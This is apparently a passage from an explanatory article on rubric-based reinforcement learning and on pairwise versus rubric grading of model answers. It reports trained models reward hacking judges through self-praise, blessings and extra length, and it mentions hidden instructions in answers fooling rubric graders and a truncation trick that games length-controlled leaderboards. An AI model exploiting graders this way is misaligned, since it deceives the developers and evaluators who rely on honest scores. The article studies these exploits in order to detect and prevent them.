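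They then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, and gave an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the general criteria. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single score worked better than a weighted sum. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it.

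The groups need careful design, as the earlier rice example shows. Its rubric gave 5 points for the verdict, 4 for bacteria and 3 for storage, and deducted 8 for the false claim about reheating. In a grouped reward, avoiding that claim earns the 8 points instead:

| Grouping | Plain correct answer | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and false claim together; bacteria and storage separate | 13/20 = 0.65 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
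| Verdict, false claim and bacteria together; storage separate | 0/20 = 0 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

The first grouping scores the plain answer well above the wrong one. The second takes away all of the plain answer's points because it omits an explanation, so the wrong answer wins. Only essential criteria should share a group with the main conclusion.

The study's full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels all of the group's points for an error such as delaying urgent care. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. The resulting model scored 36.8 on the general criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific ones. It did clearly better on both than the model from ordinary training, which scored 26.0 on the general criteria, but it was still far below the untrained model's general score of 54.1. The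 researchers attribute that high score to cautious answers that leave most of the specific requirements unmet.

Simply adding negative criteria may have no effect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Their prompt for medical rubrics also told the rubric-writing model to begin each negative criterion with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Criteria that begin with "Does not mention" penalise omissions, which encourages longer answers, as some of HealthBench's deductions do.

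### Criteria that change during training

Developers can look for new shortcuts as they appear, since a rubric's author can't foresee them all. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this. At each training step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to a question, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. o3-mini turned important differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria, removed duplicates, and added about eight criteria to the rubric for that step.

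One known shortcut is self-praise, such as a claim in the answer that its advice is the most relevant, which can raise the judge's score. People are unlikely to write a criterion against this in advance, but it is easy to spot when the answer is compared with one that lacks it. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of training is at most a multiple of the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria therefore reduces the worst possible error, although the proof doesn't show that o3-mini finds the right ones.

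The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed, human-written rubrics, on tests including GPQA-Diamond and two pairwise benchmarks. But the new criteria come from comparing two answers, which could bring back the bias that rubrics are meant to avoid. One common theme in the criteria was organisation, which is partly a matter of style. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that when the rubric and the model change together, they can reinforce each other's faults and the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

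Two newer methods limit how much the rubric can change. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors but keeps the original requirements, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

### Rubric Dropout

A simpler remedy keeps the rubric as written but uses only part of it at a time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a better answer should score well on almost any selection of criteria.

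GPT-4o mini provided the rewards, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on separate questions. These are Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | Highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

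Dropout barely changed the highest score in medicine, but it slowed the decline that followed in both subjects. Smaller models gave similar but less consistent results, and each condition had only one run. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

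Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers had the opposite effect. In medicine, Claude's late average was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unaltered rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that this put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout. With the full rubric, the best medical model scored 31.2 and the best science model scored 67.5, both higher than the late averages with dropout. Claude cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so it is too expensive to grade every answer but affordable for occasional checks. Dropout costs nothing extra, so a developer can combine it with these checks.

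Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose a stopping point without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between these probabilities should shrink as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o mini's scores couldn't be used to choose a stopping point this way because they kept rising almost to the end.

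### Detecting reward hacking

A detector is hard to test on real training because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the judge. The reward is the ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The bonus is large, since the researchers counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. Keeping the two parts separate lets them see when the bonus starts to replace real improvement.

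A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. The exploitation began after 68 steps for blessings in health answers, after 91 and 116 steps for particular words in the two subjects tested, and after 460 and 478 steps for self-praise. The model was quickest to exploit features that were already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or slightly more common. Self-praise had been more common in bad answers, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, features that often accompany good answers, such as headings and extra detail, would be among the first that a model exploits.

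Self-praise did the most damage once the model learned it. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. In a similar experiment on following instructions, self-praise lowered the score on a test with checkable requirements from 33.3 to 23.7. But the model trained to praise itself scored 10.5 on the pairwise benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model without the added bias, so a developer who relied on pairwise preference would have chosen the worse model.

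The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking. It is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not how much of each score comes from the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when the hacking began. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also detected all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three.

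This comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one strong bias, whereas a real judge has many weaker, overlapping ones. A developer can use a correct alarm to decide which earlier version of the model to restore, but someone still has to fix the reward before training continues.

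## Decide when to compare answers directly

In direct comparisons, judges favoured the model that had learned to praise itself, but marked down the one that had learned, through training with a rubric, to write long answers with more false claims. Direct comparison can therefore succeed where a rubric fails, and vice versa. In two studies from 2026, experts both compared answers directly and scored them with rubrics. The lawyers' comparisons did better than their rubric scores, but the clinicians' comparisons did little to reveal unsafe answers.

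### Lawyers grading legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers grade answers to 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting arguments against a court filing. The tasks and their rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write every answer at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The intended order of quality gave them a standard independent of both grading methods.

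For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level. The lawyers alternated between scoring the three answers with the task's rubric and comparing the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences:

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual pairs in the intended order (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
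| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The gap looks much larger in the first row because combining many judgments cancels out random error. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison has a 67% chance of favouring the intended answer, and the lawyers judge independently, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. Combining the rubric scores helped far less because they barely leaned towards the intended order.

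One lawyer's preference is much less reliable than you would expect from the 0.908. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different answers.

The time saved also depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, so the two methods needed the same number of judgments here. At the same speeds, scoring ten answers would take 47 minutes and comparing all 45 pairs would take 86. However, a grader can skip many of those pairs and still fit a Bradley–Terry ranking. The scoring times also exclude the time spent writing the rubrics.

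### Were the longer answers better?

The prompts for better answers also produced longer ones. An excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always picking the longer answer would have been much more accurate than the lawyers were.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to 300 pairs they had already judged. Each pair kept its excellent answer, but Claude wrote a new intermediate answer to replace the old one. The new answer was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old intermediate one had 800, the new one would have about 2,200.

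The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs. After the change, they preferred it in 43.7%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part that follows length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$, both in percentage points:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 13.3$, which leaves $Q = 7.0$. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

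The calculation assumes that the new answers differed from the old ones only in length. But a longer answer may also contain more useful analysis, which would give the lawyers a good reason to prefer it. Completeness was one of the six qualities, so the better answers were supposed to cover more. If Claude instead reached the word target by padding, the new answers were worse than the old ones, and the true effect of length is larger than 66%.

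The lawyers chose the intended answer in 64% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length and 66% of those with the largest, so they weren't simply following the word count. They may have relied on a general impression that one answer was more thorough, which could come from its content, its length or both. Still, the experiment shows that much of their success depended on the better answers being longer, which a grader can't count on elsewhere.

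Eight AI judges also followed the intended order more closely when they compared answers directly. Claude Opus 4.8 matched that order in 89.0% of comparisons, against 46.5% with rubric scores. But only the lawyers took part in the length experiment, so Claude may have judged the work better than they did, or it may just have favoured longer answers more consistently.

### Did the rubrics suit the task?

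The rubrics did poorly because they rarely separated the answers, even though they covered roughly the right qualities. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness. But on any one criterion that awarded points, answers from different levels received the same number about 75% of the time, which gave no help in choosing between them. Excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in only 14.1% of these comparisons, and fewer in 10.5%.

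Deductions complicated the results further. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the points it awarded rose with the intended level, but so did the points it took away:

| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers, the figure rose only from 57% to 63%.

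The rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. GPT-5.4 may have been too harsh on the long answers, or they may have contained more faults. In the second case, the rubric scores reflect faults that the intended order doesn't account for. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had found the differences between the levels realistic, and GPT-5.4 had preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs. But GPT-5.4's choices were overall preferences, so they can't show whether the excellent answers were more accurate.

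The October review *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) also objects that nobody had tested the rubrics on answers with known grades, and that all six qualities rose and fell together. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to record those differences. Yang and colleagues partly addressed the second objection by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing these answers, at 58% against 45%, but no lawyers graded them.

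*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that experts can quickly rank whole pieces of work by comparing them, but much weaker evidence that they can find legal errors this way, because the study never varied accuracy on its own.

### Clinicians choosing between medical answers

Elhassan and colleagues used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also rate answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where −1 or below means a clinically meaningful failure, such as misleading or unsafe advice. The data include 26,804 preferences from more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. These are the results for six of the models, with a Bradley–Terry coefficient as the preference score:

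| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness more than three times as often as DeepSeek-Chat. The models did not all face the same cases, so these rates aren't a fair safety ranking. GPT-4o, for example, was one of the models that had to interpret electrocardiograms, a task on which 87% of answers failed on accuracy. Image cases can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's failures, because it had none, but its written cases may have been harder than DeepSeek-Chat's.

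Within a single pair, the clinicians' choices seldom contradicted their own ratings. Among 5,168 pairs with the necessary ratings, they chose the answer they had rated less accurate in 2.1% and the answer they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. The two answers tied on accuracy in another 37% of pairs and on harmlessness in another 42%. Some of this consistency could be a halo effect, since the same person gave both the preference and the ratings.

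A model can win many votes and still fail often, because a vote doesn't record how good the winner was. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose, one of them can still win. Comparison suited the lawyers' task, which was to decide which answer was better. But to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, graders have to judge each answer separately.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the votes. Their measure, a pseudo-$R^2$, is 0 when the features are no help and approaches 1 when they predict every vote with near certainty. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, "surface" features reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731.

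The surface features' small lead doesn't show that clinicians valued polish above safety. The surface group included length, but also the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, and a complete answer can be medically better. Adding all the other features to the safety ratings also raised the measure by only 0.18, so the safety ratings already predicted most of what the surface features predicted.

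Winning answers were longer on average, yet 49.6% of long answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24.1% of short ones. Hard cases probably drew longer answers, which would explain some of that difference, but preferring longer answers clearly doesn't protect against errors.

### Estimate the result at equal length

A grader can keep the comparisons and correct for length afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Without this correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

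The correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. It starts with a regression, which finds the values that best fit the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + \phi t + d)}}$$

Here $q$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $t$ is the difference in length, $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict, and $d$ accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers pass the length difference through a function that levels off, so extra length has little further effect once an answer is already long. They then set $t$ to zero and recalculate the win rate.

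Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's length on half the instructions and are much longer on the other half. It wins 45% of the first half and 64% of the second, so its raw win rate is 54.5% and it appears to be ahead. If we ignore difficulty, the 45% win rate on the first half gives $q = -0.20$. The 64% win rate on the second half corresponds to a total of 0.58, so the longer answers add $\phi t = 0.78$. Setting $t$ to zero gives the model a 45% win rate on every instruction, which puts it behind the baseline.

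On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with human preferences but doesn't establish that the higher-ranked answers are more correct.

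The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave its best ones whole. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict that the model would do well with longer ones. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the corrected figure to 12.2%.

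### Style control on Arena

The style adjustment that LMSYS introduced in August 2024 uses the same kind of regression. It divides the difference in each feature by that feature's total across the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The full adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On Compar:IA, bold text mattered slightly more than length, so a grader shouldn't reuse weights from another set of votes.

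The site, now named Arena, extended the method in 2025 with *Sentiment Control*. It also adjusted for each answer's number of emojis and its tone, which a Gemini model classified. Very positive answers had won 64% of votes against neutral ones. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more corrections in May 2026, both for battles that begin partway through a conversation. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for voters favouring models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. The published style-controlled rankings also remain in use. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a May 2026 model, was missing from the data, Arena's staff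 added it.

Arena doesn't apply the adjustment everywhere. In August 2025 it switched its ranking of search assistants back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry method by default, because style affected those votes differently and the staff wanted to study the effect first.

### What a correction can remove

The correction can also hide a genuine lead. In the example with win rates of 45% and 64%, the numbers would be the same if the second half of the instructions had needed longer answers and the model had written them well. LMSYS gives the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Removing real differences in quality may be why Compar:IA's fully adjusted ranking agreed less well with independent tests.

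Tone raises the same problem. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes on Arena, and the staff suggest this comes from requests such as "Roast me". For someone who wants a comic insult, a harsh tone is part of a good answer, but an adjustment that removes the average effect of tone would treat it as irrelevant to quality.

It is therefore best to publish the raw and corrected rankings together. If a model ranks very differently in the two, someone should check a sample of its answers for errors to see whether the extra length was useful. A correction also works only on averages and measured features. It can't reverse a particular vote for a confident wrong answer, and it leaves any reward for confidence in place unless confidence is one of those features.

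### Tasks that suit a comparison

Comparison works best for qualities that readers recognise but can't easily list in advance, such as whether a closing argument is persuasive or a letter of condolence is kind. It also suits choices that are already relative, such as which of two drafts to send, and it can separate answers that got the same score when graded separately. Several people should judge each pair if possible, since the lawyers' combined verdicts were much better than their individual ones.

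The legal review also reports that pairwise ranking did better than absolute scoring for essays and was harder to fool with stock phrases added to an answer. Attacks that hid instructions in the answers succeeded against rubric graders 56.9% of the time on average.

The review objects to bare preferences mainly because they only show how an answer ranks against others. They don't show a student what to improve, and they can't provide a grade that still holds when the other answers change. Comparisons are therefore a poor choice for a pass mark or a safety requirement, and they are unnecessary when a question has a definite answer.

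### Use criteria to guide the choice

A grader can also compare answers against a rubric, by showing the judge the rubric with both answers and asking which one meets it better. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* reports that a judge working this way matched ordinary rubric scoring on US law exams. However, a rubric alone may not stop style from influencing the judge, since the judges' rankings for style in Feuer and colleagues' study were almost the same as their rankings for overall quality. PRePair is one way to make the judge look at the content first, by having it analyse each answer alone before comparing them.

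*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses criteria to check preferences between legal answers. Annotators with legal training write a rubric from the reference answer and the requirements of the task. A program or a model then scores the candidate answers, and the researchers pair answers whose scores differ clearly, leaving out trivially easy pairs. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep the pair only if the annotator agrees with the scores. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many close or disputed pairs, which are often the hardest for a judge.

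Researchers can also use criteria to reverse votes that have already been cast. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a preference whenever the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then recalculated the ranking. Based on the pairs with complete ratings, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes, yet it changed the order of the models. This method still can't identify pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

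A grader can deal with that by checking the essential facts before making any comparison. Suppose two emails tell a client whether some share warrants have expired. The grader first checks the date in each email against the agreement:

1. If only one email has the right date, it wins, however well the other is written.
2. If both are right, the judge compares them on a named criterion, such as how clearly they tell the client what to do next. It sees them in both orders.
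3. If both are wrong, the grader records two failures and no winner.

The third rule resembles the "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena, but graders apply a stated requirement instead of relying on a general impression. They can then report the share of answers that fail the first check beside the ranking, so that a high win rate doesn't hide a model's dangerous mistakes.

There is still little direct evidence for such combinations. According to the legal review, nobody has tested comparisons against fixed sample answers in which the judge gives a reason for each criterion. Until someone does, a grader can run the four-answer test on the whole procedure, including the factual check, to see whether a polished wrong answer still beats a plain correct one.
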